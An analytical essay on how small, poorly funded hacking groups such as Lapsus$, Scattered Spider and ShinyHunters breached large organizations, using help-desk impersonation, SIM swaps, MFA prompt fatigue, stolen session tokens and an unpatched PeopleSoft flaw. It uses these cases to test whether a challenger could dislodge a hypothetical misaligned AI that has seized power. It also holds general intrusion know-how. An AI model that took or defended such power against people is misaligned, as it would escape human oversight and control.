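# How small, poorly funded hackers breach well-defended organizations, and what that shows about attacking a superhumanly defended AI

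## What is the claim, and what counts as a weak attacker or a strong defender?

An intrusion is unauthorized access to an organization's systems, whatever the intruder does afterwards. Security planners usually rank intruders by their resources, from lone amateurs to criminal gangs to the intelligence services of large states, and they expect a defence that stops a gang to stop an amateur too. Some well-known recent intrusions don't fit this ranking well. Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, got into some of the largest technology companies in 2021 and 2022. Hackers working for North Korea, a poor country under international sanctions, have stolen billions of dollars from financial firms.

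The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) gives the clearest official statement of the puzzle. The Board, a US government body of officials and industry experts that examined major incidents, asked how organizations could hope to hold off crime syndicates and states when a group like Lapsus$ had so easily breached well-funded security programmes. Joyce, who sat on the Board while he was the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, said more bluntly in *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023) that cheap, familiar techniques had worked against some of the best-defended companies in the world. But the Board also found that some of Lapsus$'s attempts failed, and that organizations with mature, layered defences held up best.

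The same cases also bear on AI. Suppose a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, already holds power and defends its systems better than any human could. Call it the incumbent AI, and call the weaker party trying to dislodge it, human or AI, the challenger. If teenagers can get into companies with enormous security budgets, perhaps a challenger could get into the incumbent's systems. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "weak", "strong" and "get into" mean.

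### The stages of an intrusion

Tarn Freight is an invented company with 40,000 employees, a large security team and an outside firm that runs its IT help desk. Three people who have never met in person want its customer database.

The attackers begin by reading employees' public profiles, which show who works in which department and who reports to whom, and suppliers' advertisements that name Tarn as a client. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that groups like Lapsus$ used this kind of information to impersonate staff.

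To get in, one of the three then texts a help-desk contractor a link to a copy of Tarn's login page, and she types in her password. This is phishing, in which an impostor's message or call leads the recipient to hand over a credential or otherwise let the intruder in. Phishing is one form of social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving a person rather than by defeating software.

The password is not enough, because Tarn uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof at login. How much protection this adds depends on the second proof. Codes sent by text message are the weakest common kind. An intruder can get them through a SIM swap, which means having the victim's phone number moved to the intruder's phone. An app that generates codes does not rely on the phone company, but the fake page can ask for that code too. If an app only asks the user to press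 "approve", an intruder can trigger requests until a tired employee presses it. Phishing-resistant MFA blocks these attacks with a second proof, such as a hardware key, that works only on the genuine site, so the contractor has nothing she could pass on to an impostor.

Attackers can also get around the login by stealing a session token, a digital pass that a site gives a user's browser after she logs in. The token keeps her logged in, and anyone who holds it can skip the login, including the second proof. Some fake pages pass the victim's login to the real site and keep the token that the site sends back.

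The contractor works for the help-desk firm, and her account is an example of third-party access, which is entry to an organization's systems held by a supplier, contractor or outsourced help desk. Tarn may have given hardware keys to all 40,000 of its own people while the supplier's staff still receive codes by text. The three intruders could also have looked for a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has issued a fix. The researchers who briefed the Board saw no zero-days in the intrusions it studied. Any software flaws exploited in those intrusions were well known and already had fixes.

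The contractor's account can only read support tickets and reset some passwords. The intruders need more privileges, so they search the shared folders and chat channels that she can see. The Board reports that such searches turned up, among other things, administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and keys to cloud systems in a workplace chat tool. An intruder who logs in with a real administrator's password looks much like the administrator in the records.

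The three then move between systems, which security people call lateral movement. They use the administrator's account to get into the ticketing system, then the file servers, then the cloud account that holds the customer database. They mostly use the same remote-access tools as Tarn's own technicians. They also create a spare account and register one of their own phones as a second proof of identity, so they can get back in even if Tarn changes the administrator's password the next morning. Eviction, which means removing an intruder and restoring trustworthy control of the systems, is therefore a much bigger job than closing the hole the intruder came through.

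Finally they reach the database, copy it and demand money. Tarn's lorries keep running throughout the attack, but other intruders with the same access might have deleted the data, locked the systems or redirected payments.

Tarn had several chances to stop this. Hardware keys for suppliers would have blocked the phishing, and a rule against passwords in shared folders would have left the intruders with only a help-desk account. An alarm on new administrator accounts might have caught them halfway, and requiring a second person's approval for bulk downloads might have stopped them at the end. Defence in depth means having several independent controls, so that one failure does not give the attacker the whole system. If one administrator account can switch off the alarm and approve the download, those two controls are not independent, and an attacker who takes over that account can get past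 both.

### Wealth, spending and working controls

An organization can be rich and spend heavily on security, yet have controls that fail when tested. People who call a victim "strong" often don't separate these facts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, described companies as "well-resourced and well-defended". RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed organizations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, among them US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. These cases are good evidence that spending does not guarantee safety, but weaker evidence that attackers beat controls that worked.

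Here, a well-defended organization is one whose security controls work when tested. Outsiders can look up a company's wealth and sometimes its security budget, but they seldom see its controls. Even the Board got material from only six of the twelve targeted organizations it contacted; four declined and two did not respond.

If a successful intrusion by itself proves that an organization's controls did not work, then nobody can ever breach a well-defended organization, and the claim is false by definition. A fair test needs evidence about the controls other than the outcome of the attack, such as an audit done beforehand or a record of similar organizations that the same attackers tried and failed to enter.

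RAND's framework pairs each of five levels of attacker with a security level (SL1 to SL5), the protection that would probably stop an attacker of that level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to work out the top level in detail. SL5 has yet to be built, and the standard's drafters want to keep it achievable by 2028 or 2029. In these terms, the strict form of the claim would be that a low-level attacker beats a defence rated for a higher level. Almost nobody who cites Lapsus$ has that in mind. RAND designed the levels for protecting the weights of AI models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) and published them two years after the main Lapsus$ attacks, so they fit the victims only loosely.

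### Money, skill and what an attacker can rent

An under-resourced attacker is a person, group or state unit with far less money, staff or equipment than its target. The definition leaves out skill because a seventeen-year-old with no savings may have spent years learning how help desk staff think, and a well-paid team may be mediocre.

What an attacker can rent or buy is also separate from its size and funding, because a small group with little money can still draw on years of other people's work. The Cyber Safety Review Board described a market in which brokers sell working access to particular companies, malware operators sell stolen passwords, and other criminals carry out SIM swaps for a fee. The intruders it studied mostly used other people's tools, and some paid the brokers in cryptocurrency stolen or extorted from earlier victims.

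This complicates the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender must spend to prevent it. RAND separated the total cost of an attack, including developing the tools, from the marginal cost of using those tools again. If a browser flaw costs $500,000 to find or buy (RAND's illustrative figure), using it a second time costs far less. RAND was describing states that stockpile such tools, but criminal markets similarly spread a tool's cost over many customers. So an attacker may spend only a few thousand dollars on an intrusion that relied on tools costing far more to develop.

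RAND put funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure on one scale of operational capacity (OC), and acknowledged that this was a simplification. The levels describe operations, so one group can appear at different levels on different days. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprinted the definitions in full. Each level covers operations up to roughly the following size:

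| Level | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | What it starts with | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
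| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

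A teenage group like Lapsus$ probably belongs between OC2 and OC3. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members as of April 2022, which matches the headcount of OC3, but they were hardly experienced professionals working on a months-long project. Its budget is harder to classify. The group offered telephone-company insiders as much as $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps, twice the OC2 budget for a whole operation, but the offer doesn't prove that it paid anyone that much.

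A North Korean state unit ranks higher, probably at OC4 for its most important thefts and OC3 for routine ones. RAND cited an allegation that the country spends between 10 and 20 percent of its military budget, around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. If that is an annual figure, it would cover forty to eighty operations a year at the OC4 ceiling. That is far less than the $3.7 billion or more that the US Department of Defense allocated to cyber operations in 2020, but it may be far more than a young financial firm's security budget. A poor country's hacking unit can be richer than its victim, and in that case it would not count as a weak attacker.

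Other researchers keep the dimensions separate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares RAND's five levels with two other schemes. One grades only sophistication, in seven steps from "none" to "strategic". The other, for biological misuse, separates individuals from groups and rates each on several capabilities. The separation matters here because an attacker with little money and equipment could still be very skilled if it were itself an AI.

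### The inference under test

The argument that an AI would be vulnerable because teenage hackers have breached well-defended organizations works only if four premises are all true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent.

1. *Weak attackers often beat strong defenders.* Evidence that the victims lacked controls that work under test would count against this, and so would evidence that the attackers had more money, skill or rented help than the story allows. "Often" also needs a denominator. RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation, and RAND noted that many attempts make at least one success more likely. With a 1 percent chance per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A long list of victims is therefore compatible with a very high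 rate of failure, and a challenger may not get a hundred attempts.

2. *They succeed because of features that every large defender has.* The candidates are familiar: staff whom an impostor can fool, suppliers with access, passwords in the wrong place. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated social engineering, exposed credentials and misconfiguration as feasible even at OC1, and the study put this down mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side. The premise would suffer if the intrusions turned out to depend on optional faults, such as codes sent by text message, that some large organizations had already removed, and if those organizations then held. It matters here that RAND's 2024 scoring, whose method the later study adapted, assumed an average technology company with commonly available protections. Ratings against such a target show little about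 the best defenders.

3. *An incumbent AI would have those features too.* Suppose the weak points belong to organizations made of people, with tired employees and a help desk that wants to be helpful. A defender that had replaced those people with copies of itself might then lack them, and the analogy would fail. It would survive better if the weak points come from size and complexity, or if the AI still depended on human staff, outside suppliers and old software.

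4. *A break-in would be enough to dislodge it.* Tarn's intruders copied a database while Tarn went on moving freight. The premise would be in trouble if real victims mostly kept control of their systems, evicted the intruders and carried on, or if the intruders never held anything that the victim needed in order to function. In its favour would be cases in which a small group took lasting control from a stronger owner, or did damage from which the owner never recovered.

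## How did Lapsus$ get into some of the largest technology companies?

Lapsus$ is the usual example for people who argue that weak attackers often beat strong defenders, and few criminal groups have left so much evidence. Its members boasted about their intrusions on the messaging service Telegram, sometimes before they had finished. The Cyber Safety Review Board later reconstructed their methods using information from nearly 40 organizations and individuals and about 130 public sources.

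The Board did not try to determine which intrusions Lapsus$ carried out. Members moved between several overlapping groups that worked in similar ways, and security firms disagreed about who had done what. Most of the Board's findings therefore describe the groups together rather than Lapsus$ alone.

### The group and its victims

Lapsus$ had a forerunner in a group led by a 17-year-old in Florida. In July 2020 the group phoned Twitter employees, posed as the company's IT staff and tricked some of them into giving up their logins. The callers then reached Twitter's internal support tools, took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other famous users, and posted a bitcoin scam that took in a little over $100,000. They didn't have to break Twitter's software because Twitter had already built a tool that could change who controlled an account, and many employees could use it.

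The Lapsus$ name appeared in 2021. Most of its eight to ten known members lived in the United Kingdom and Brazil. According to some accounts the Board received, they came from two older groups, a Portuguese-speaking one that had harassed Brazilian politicians and one that specialized in SIM swaps. Lapsus$ let its tens of thousands of Telegram followers vote on whom to attack next.

London police arrested seven people over the case in March 2022, the oldest of whom was 21. The best known, Arion Kurtaj from Oxford, was 16 and 17 during the hacks. A 17-year-old co-defendant took part in attempts to blackmail the phone company BT and the chip maker Nvidia, according to The Record's *British court convicts two teen Lapsus$ members of hacking tech firms*. One researcher told the Board of a member who had posted about breaking into networks at the age of 11 or 12.

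The table lists the main victims. Most of the data volumes come from the Board's list, which combines company disclosures, press reports and the attackers' own claims. The entries for BT, Uber and Rockstar come mainly from the British prosecutors' case, as reported in Help Net Security's *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (2026).

| Victim | When | What the intruders took |
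|---|---|---|
| BT/EE (phone company) | 2021 | Remote access to its systems, which prosecutors linked to a jump in unauthorized SIM swaps that November |
| Brazil's health ministry | December 2021 | 50 terabytes, including COVID-19 vaccination records, which the intruders copied and then deleted |
| Okta (login services) | January 2022 | Use of internal support tools; two active customers affected |
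| Nvidia (chips) | February 2022 | About 150 gigabytes published, out of a claimed terabyte, including two code-signing certificates |
| Samsung (electronics) | March 2022 | 190 gigabytes of source code, published |
| Microsoft | March 2022 | 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 projects, published |
| Uber | September 2022 | Internal data, some of which Kurtaj also deleted |
| Rockstar Games | September 2022 | 90 videos of the unreleased game Grand Theft Auto VI, published |

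Criminals later used Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which show which company a piece of software comes from, to sign malware. Apart from those certificates, Lapsus$ mostly took copies of source code, videos and internal messages.

### Ways past the login

Lapsus$ used a real user's login in most of these intrusions. The easiest way to get one was to buy it, either as a stolen password or session token or as ready-made access from a broker. Many stolen logins come from infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from infected computers. Microsoft's security team reported in March 2022 that the group bought passwords and tokens and also used an infostealer itself.

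An attacker who buys a password still has to get past the second proof of identity, but a bought session token gets past both checks. The Board found that a buyer could start an attack on even a well-defended company for a few thousand dollars. It also cited the security firm Recorded Future, which had seen the number of stolen credentials for sale rise by 600 percent in a year.

An intruder with only a password still needed the second proof. If that was a code sent by text or read out in a call, a SIM swap sent it to the intruder's phone. The Board heard of phone-shop employees who carried out swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. Lapsus$ also hijacked the accounts of phone-company staff and used them to make the swaps itself. This required customers' personal details, which some members got by posing as police officers. US law lets phone and internet companies hand over customer records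 at once when the police report a danger to life, and the companies often had no way to check that a request was genuine. Lapsus$ once used its access to a US carrier to target the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protections.

Repeated MFA prompts worked against apps that only ask the user to tap "approve", and they cost nothing beyond the stolen password. The prompts sometimes came late at night, and in a few cases the intruder also messaged the employee, posing as the help desk, and urged them to accept. Lapsus$ got into Uber with repeated prompts, then found an administrator's login in a script on a badly configured shared drive, according to an analysis by the security firm CyberArk that the Board cites. A setting called number matching closes much of this gap by making the user type a number from the login screen into the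 app. An employee who isn't logging in has no number to type, though an impostor could still give them one.

Lapsus$ called help desks to exploit the procedure for people who have lost their login. Microsoft described a native-sounding English speaker who answered the usual identity questions with information gathered beforehand and asked for a reset, sometimes of a privileged account. This takes little except preparation. Even a very strong login system is not much use if a support worker will reset the login for any caller who sounds convincing.

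Lapsus$ also advertised on Telegram for employees of companies it wanted to enter, and Microsoft found cases in which someone accepted. For a fee, the recruit handed over a password and approved the MFA prompt, or installed remote-control software on a work computer. Even a hardware key does little against the remote-control method, because a real employee logs in on the genuine site and then gives the intruder control of the computer. Prices probably varied widely, from the few hundred dollars that some phone-shop staff accepted to the $20,000 a week mentioned earlier.

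All of these methods also work against a company's suppliers, which were often easier to breach. Some of the companies that spoke to the Board had left outsourcing firms out of their risk planning, and most contracts did not make clear who was responsible for preventing an intrusion or responding to one. The control that fails here is the boundary between the company and outsiders, because the supplier's employees already have a way through it and an attacker needs only to compromise one of them.

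### Okta, through its support contractor

Thousands of companies use Okta's login service to sign their employees in to work systems, so an intruder with enough access inside Okta could in principle reach all of those companies.

In January 2022 an intruder took control of a laptop belonging to a customer support engineer at Sitel, a firm to which Okta had outsourced some of its support. The laptop gave access to Okta's internal support tools. The Board judged that the intruder's real target was Okta's customers, not Sitel or Okta, and called the case a remarkable example of a creative three-stage supply chain attack. According to press reports of leaked documents, the spreadsheet of passwords mentioned earlier was part of this intrusion.

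Okta at first said the intruder had remote access to the laptop during a five-day window, from 16 to 21 January. Many customers heard nothing about the breach until March, when Lapsus$ posted screenshots on Telegram. Okta ultimately concluded from a forensic report that the attack had affected two active customers.

The attack went well until its last stage, then achieved rather little, so it is mixed evidence about strong defenders. Lapsus$ got to Okta's tools without having to fool anyone at Okta, which supports the idea that large organizations have weak points outside the organizations themselves. But the attack affected only two of Okta's thousands of customers, and it's hard to tell from outside how much of that was due to limits on the support tools and how much to the intruder running out of time.

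### Inside the network

The usual picture of Lapsus$ as teenagers who talked their way in is roughly right, but once inside, they also relied on old software flaws. One security company estimated for the Board that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$'s compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many large companies keep their user accounts and permissions.

This figure is one company's estimate, and it concerns what the group did after it had got in. The Board placed it in a passage on unpatched flaws, but elsewhere wrote of Active Directory systems that were "misconfigured or unpatched", so bad settings may account for part of the total. The Board gave no percentage for entry itself, and said only that a limited set of the groups got in through known flaws in software or configuration.

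Even so, the estimate matters for the second premise, that weak attackers succeed because of features every large defender has. If the estimate is about right, around half of the Lapsus$ intrusions used a weakness that the victim's technicians could have fixed. A large organization may always have employees whom a caller can fool, but it can patch its directory.

The Board found that expensive software for protecting individual computers did little against an impostor who logged in as a real employee. Some of the groups also switched off or bypassed security software, in one case with a malicious driver (a low-level program that the operating system trusts) signed with a certificate stolen from another victim.

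According to Microsoft, when Lapsus$ gained top-level control of a company's cloud account, it created its own administrator accounts, arranged to receive all the company's email, and locked the company out by removing every other administrator. It often went on to delete systems. Then it joined the victim's internal calls about the crisis. The Board heard of one instance in which Lapsus$ took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the victim watched.

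These cases are much closer than the source-code thefts to what a challenger would need, because the intruder briefly held the controls instead of the owner. They also depended on the company's choice to set up its account so that a single level of administrator could remove all the others.

### How Microsoft interrupted a theft

Lapsus$ breached Microsoft in March 2022. On 20 March it posted a screenshot on Telegram from one of the company's code servers, apparently while the group still had access.

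Microsoft said its investigators were already examining the compromised account because of intelligence about the group, and that the public boast made them move faster and cut the intruder off mid-operation. They found that Lapsus$ had taken over a single account with limited access. Lapsus$ still published 37 gigabytes of code, but Microsoft said that no customer code or data was involved and that it does not rely on keeping its source code secret.

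Microsoft was describing its own breach and had reasons to make it sound contained, but the Board also recorded an instance, probably the same one, in which attackers lost their access by announcing it. The Board thought the groups sometimes put speed ahead of strategy and missed more valuable data. A more patient intruder would have kept quiet, so it is hard to know how long the theft would have lasted if Microsoft had relied only on its own monitoring. A challenger with a serious purpose would be unlikely to warn an incumbent AI this way.

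### Rockstar, from a hotel room

Police arrested Kurtaj on 22 January 2022 and again on 31 March, and the Nvidia intrusion took place between the two arrests, according to Information Age's *teenagers charged over hacking spree*. By September he was on bail. Police had moved him to a Travelodge hotel in Bicester, near Oxford, after threats from rival hackers, and had confiscated his computer, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why was the GTA 6 hacker released the same day*.

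He first attacked Revolut, a financial technology firm, and accessed the information of around 5,000 customers. Insurance Journal (2023) reported from the trial that he attacked Uber two days later, and then Rockstar Games. His equipment was a mobile phone, the hotel's television and Wi-Fi, and an Amazon Fire Stick, a small device that plugs into a television to stream video.

At Rockstar he copied the 90 videos and posted them online under the name TeaPotUberHacker. He also got into the company's workplace chat on Slack and told all staff that he would start releasing the game's source code unless someone contacted him within 24 hours. Police then found him in the hotel room. Insurance Journal (2023) reported from the trial that investigators connected an iPhone partly hidden under the bed covers to some of the hacks.

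The Fire Stick made the story famous, but it probably gets too much credit for the hack. Gfinity Esports' *GTA 6 leaker committed huge hack with a Travelodge TV*, citing the BBC, reported that Kurtaj used the device to connect to cloud computing services. If so, remote computers did the processing and the television served as a screen. Commsrisk, a site about telecoms risks, complained that newspapers had glamorized well-known techniques such as SIM swaps by calling Kurtaj a genius.

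Someone with a working login can use it from almost any device, so the hard part is getting the login. Prosecutors listed Kurtaj's equipment in their published account but didn't explain how he got past Rockstar's defenses. The case is therefore good evidence that an intruder needs very little hardware, but it reveals little about which of Rockstar's controls failed.

The basic facts are firmer than in most hacking cases. A jury found in 2023 that Kurtaj carried out the hacks, though this was not an ordinary conviction because doctors had found him unfit to stand trial. He pleaded guilty to six charges in November 2026, after a court had lifted his hospital order, according to IBTimes UK's *Gta 6 Hacker Arion Kurtaj Walks Free Despite Seven-Year Jail Sentence* (2026). The court left seven more charges on file, so he has not admitted everything attributed to him.

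### How far "under-resourced" holds

Lapsus$ easily meets the definition of an under-resourced attacker. It had few members, several of them school-aged, and its victims included some of the most valuable companies in the world.

Lapsus$ did have some money, though. Prosecutors accused Kurtaj and his co-defendant of a SIM-swapping scheme that took about £100,000 from the cryptocurrency accounts of five people, Information Age reported. At $5,000 per attack, which is one reading of the Board's "few thousand dollars", that would have paid for about 25 attacks. Nothing shows that the two spent the money this way, but the sums suggest that a teenager could fund many attacks on a large company by stealing from a few people.

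That kind of money could buy a lot on the criminal market, where even SIM swaps were for sale. Krebs on Security (2025) described a group that phished the credentials of employees at the big wireless carriers in the US and UK, sold SIM swaps as a service, and advertised a price list in 2022. So in many of these cases, the attacker could fairly be described as a small team plus a sizable criminal industry.

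Companies have reason to worry about teenage hackers, because teenagers can buy access from brokers. The comparison with attacking an incumbent AI is weaker. The brokers' trade works because thousands of companies run similar systems, employ people who reuse passwords on infected home computers, and interest many buyers. Lapsus$ could also choose among targets. If it couldn't get into one famous company, another would do nearly as well for publicity or extortion. A challenger to an incumbent AI has one target, and it could buy access only if somebody had already broken in and was willing to sell.

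The hackers' skill is harder to assess. The judge who sentenced Kurtaj in 2026 called him "a very talented young man", while a fellow hacker quoted by Commsrisk said he had the brain of an eight-year-old. The Board saw simple methods alongside more advanced technical knowledge, and was most struck by how well the groups understood their targets' business, including who handled what, which supplier had access, and how the company would respond to a crisis. Young people can learn much of this for free, from public information and from each other.

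Lapsus$ went quiet after September 2022, and the FBI attributed this to the arrests. The Board could not rule out that the remaining members had joined other groups. The trade in stolen logins and SIM swaps continued. Thalha Jubair allegedly helped run the SIM-swapping service that Krebs on Security described, and US prosecutors have since accused him of belonging to another group, Scattered Spider.

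## Why did the same methods keep working from 2023 to 2026?

Security firms use the name Scattered Spider for a loose group of teenagers and young adults, mostly in the US and the UK, who used many of Lapsus$'s methods for large-scale extortion. According to Microsoft, they started in early 2022 by attacking phone companies and outsourcing firms to get SIM swaps, which they sold to other criminals or used to steal cryptocurrency from wealthy people. Within about a year they were extorting companies over stolen data.

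In mid-2023 they became affiliates of ALPHV, a ransomware operation whose software encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can charge for unlocking them. Microsoft found this notable because Eastern European ransomware gangs had historically refused to deal with native English speakers. The group was good at deceiving people, and now it could shut companies down with professional software it hadn't had to write.

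### Overlapping crews and brands

Each security firm defines hacking groups from the intrusions it sees, so the firms' names for them overlap without matching exactly. Microsoft's "Octo Tempest" is roughly the same group as Scattered Spider. ShinyHunters is an older name that thieves of user databases have used since 2019. In August 2025 a Telegram channel called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters appeared, and the people running it claimed to include members of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters.

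There is fairly good evidence that these groups share people. The FBI, quoted in Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026), describes The Com as a largely English-speaking network of thousands of mostly young criminals who team up, add others and split apart as a job requires. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that experts regard Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters as an amalgamation of the three groups. The claim that they formally merged relies more on the members' own posts.

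Who leads ShinyHunters is less clear. Unnamed sources told KrebsOnSecurity that a teenager in Jordan, known online as Rey, had taken over the group by September 2026 and had been quarrelling with a Dutch hacker over the brand and its data. That month, Dutch police arrested a man whom the FBI called an alleged leader. The group said he had no association with it.

The login company Okta found some of the best evidence of how a crew relates to a brand. Since March 2026 it has tracked a crew that registers fake login sites for particular companies. Until September, ShinyHunters listed the crew's targets on its leak site, where it names victims and publishes their data, one to 28 days after the crew registered the fake sites. The leak site then went offline, but the crew kept registering fake sites. On 16 November a new leak site called Inception appeared, listing organizations for which the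 crew had set up fake sites six to 19 days earlier. Okta concluded that the crew had very likely changed brands, though it did not say that the crew runs Inception. Inception claims that its victims include the chip maker AMD and PepsiCo, but nobody has verified this.

Other people have borrowed the name. According to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), the security firm Cyble concluded that a leak site launched on 23 November belonged to the real ShinyHunters, partly because its operators held the group's old cryptographic signing keys. Cyble concluded that two rivals were impostors relisting old breaches. So a report that ShinyHunters breached a company often means only that someone using the name has claimed it.

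The FBI says ShinyHunters and its associates have breached more than 140 organizations since 2025 and collected at least $70 million in extortion payments, according to Cybernews' *ShinyHunters insists it is “fine” after FBI arrests alleged leader*. That averages about $500,000 per organization, though presumably many paid nothing. The total would pay for seventy operations at the $1 million ceiling that RAND set for well-known criminal groups.

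### Calls to the help desk

In September 2023 Scattered Spider attacked MGM Resorts, one of the largest casino companies in the US. By most accounts, one of the hackers found an employee's details online, phoned MGM's help desk and posed as that employee. Many of MGM's systems went offline, and room keys and cash machines stopped working. Its rival Caesars Entertainment was breached around the same time and told US regulators that someone had deceived an outsourced IT support vendor. Sources disagree about whether Scattered Spider was behind that breach.

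Scattered Spider's help desk calls worked much like those of Lapsus$, with the caller asking for a new password, a new second authentication factor or both. Microsoft reported in 2023 that some callers copied the speech of the employee they were impersonating, while others posed as new hires, whose login problems look routine. It also reported that callers talked employees into removing the hardware keys from their own accounts.

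Extra checks sometimes failed too. Some companies required a manager's approval for password resets, so the intruders used a manager's hijacked account to approve their own requests. They also took over the accounts of security staff, switched off protective software, and set mailboxes to delete warning emails from security vendors. An intruder who held the right accounts could defeat all of these defenses.

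Marks & Spencer, a large British retailer, suffered a similar intrusion in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the intruder had got in through a sophisticated impersonation, and that the entry also involved a third party. Commentators usually attribute the attack to Scattered Spider. British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over this and two other attacks on retailers. The M&S attack came more than three years after an intruder reached Okta's support tools through a contractor's laptop, and a year and a half after the attack on MGM.

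### Calls that seem to come from the help desk

If a company tightens its rules for resetting logins, attackers can instead phone its employees and pose as the help desk. ShinyHunters repeatedly made such calls in 2025 and 2026, often to reach customer records held by an outside cloud service.

Many companies keep their customer records with Salesforce, which lets them connect other programs to their accounts. In a 2025 campaign, callers persuaded employees to approve a modified version of a Salesforce tool for exporting data. Once approved, the tool could copy whatever the employee was allowed to see. Google disclosed in August 2025 that it was among the victims and that the attackers had copied contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Google is one of the richest and most technically capable defenders, although these were ordinary business records and not its most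 closely guarded systems.

In another campaign that summer, thieves stole the tokens that Drift, a sales chat tool, used to connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens to copy the customers' data directly, so they didn't have to deceive anyone at those companies. The hackers claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records this way. Both campaigns relied on standing permissions that companies had given to other programs and rarely reviewed, and neither required a flaw in Salesforce's own software.

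Universities were also easy to reach. Harvard confirmed that attackers used phone-based phishing in November 2025 to get into its alumni and fundraising systems, and a later analysis counted 850,500 exposed accounts, according to Cybernews' *Harvard breach compromised records from 851,000 unique accounts* (2026). Harvard did not name the attackers, but ShinyHunters claimed the breach and published the data.

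An unnamed hacker claimed to have used one employee's account at the University of Pennsylvania to get into the university's remote-access network, Salesforce data, shared files and two analytics systems, according to TechRadar's *Harvard University reveals data breach exposed 851,000 accounts* (2026). The university confirmed the incident but, as far as TechRadar reports, not the list of systems. If the hacker was right, one account was enough because of single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once and then use many services. It leaves a company with only one login per employee to protect properly, but anyone who steals that login can reach everything the employee uses.

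In February 2026 a ShinyHunters member who spoke native Dutch phoned Odido, the largest mobile phone company in the Netherlands, and tricked an employee into logging in at a fake website, KrebsOnSecurity reports. The group then stole data on more than 6.2 million people, about a third of the Dutch population.

Surprisingly, the intruders copied 6.2 million records after deceiving one employee. Customer service staff may need to look up any customer, but they don't need to download every customer's record. With a cap of 200 customers a day, copying that many records through one account would take 85 years. It is unclear whether Odido had no such cap or the intruders found a way around one.

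The callers also prepare well. ReversingLabs, a security firm that studied the Inception campaign, found that the fake pages copied whichever login service the target used and forwarded victims to the company's real login system. Most of the pages imitated Okta, but one imitated a different product, evidently because the crew had checked what its target used. None of the confirmed web addresses had email set up, because the crew gave them out by phone. Even an expensive email filter can't catch such an attack.

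### The PeopleSoft flaw and the slow patch

Large organizations use Oracle's PeopleSoft software to manage payroll, personnel and student records. In 2026 ShinyHunters attacked it without having to deceive anyone, because a flaw let anybody who could reach one administrative component over the internet run commands on the server without logging in.

Mandiant's *ShinyHunters Targets Education Sector with Oracle PeopleSoft Exploit* (2026) dated the attacks to between 27 May and 9 June. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, called the PeopleSoft flaw a zero-day because Oracle published its alert only on 10 June. But Lapsus$ and the groups around it had apparently succeeded without zero-days. Oracle (2026) credited three researchers at the security company TrendAI with reporting the PeopleSoft flaw, and it is unclear how ShinyHunters learned of it.

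Mandiant warned more than 100 organizations whose systems looked exposed, 68 percent of them in higher education. Several blocked the attack or fixed the weakness in time, while others lost data. Cal-CSIC, California's cybersecurity centre, repeated the hackers' claim that they had compromised more than 100 organizations and taken data from nearly 300 PeopleSoft systems in its *CSIC Cyber Advisory Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation Impacting Oracle PeopleSoft* (2026). The victims Google confirmed include the University of Nottingham, the US association of insurance regulators and the car maker Nissan, according to Infobae's *Google revela que el grupo de hackers ShinnyHunters volvió a atacar sistemas* (2026).

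The intruders were skilled in some ways, but they carelessly left folders on their own servers open to the public. Mandiant studied a record of the commands they had typed, which was in those folders. It showed that after getting into one victim, they had tried a fixed list of common usernames and passwords on neighbouring machines. Even with a zero-day, they relied partly on the victim having weak passwords.

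At first it was unclear whether Oracle had released a proper fix. SecurityWeek reported in June that Oracle had issued temporary workarounds and that patches did not appear to be available. On 12 June, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organizations in *Critical Vulnerability in Oracle PeopleSoft Enterprise PeopleTools* (2026) that updates were out and should be installed immediately. Customers had to log in to Oracle's website to see which patches existed, which may explain the confusion. Also on 12 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the flaw.

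Many organizations did not install the patch, perhaps because patching a payroll system means testing the new version and taking the system down, and a failed update can leave thousands of people unpaid. A web application firewall, which screens requests before they reach the software, is a quicker remedy because the organization can add a blocking rule without touching PeopleSoft. Mandiant had warned on 11 June that rules that only inspect the contents of requests were not enough. It advised organizations to block all outside access to the vulnerable component.

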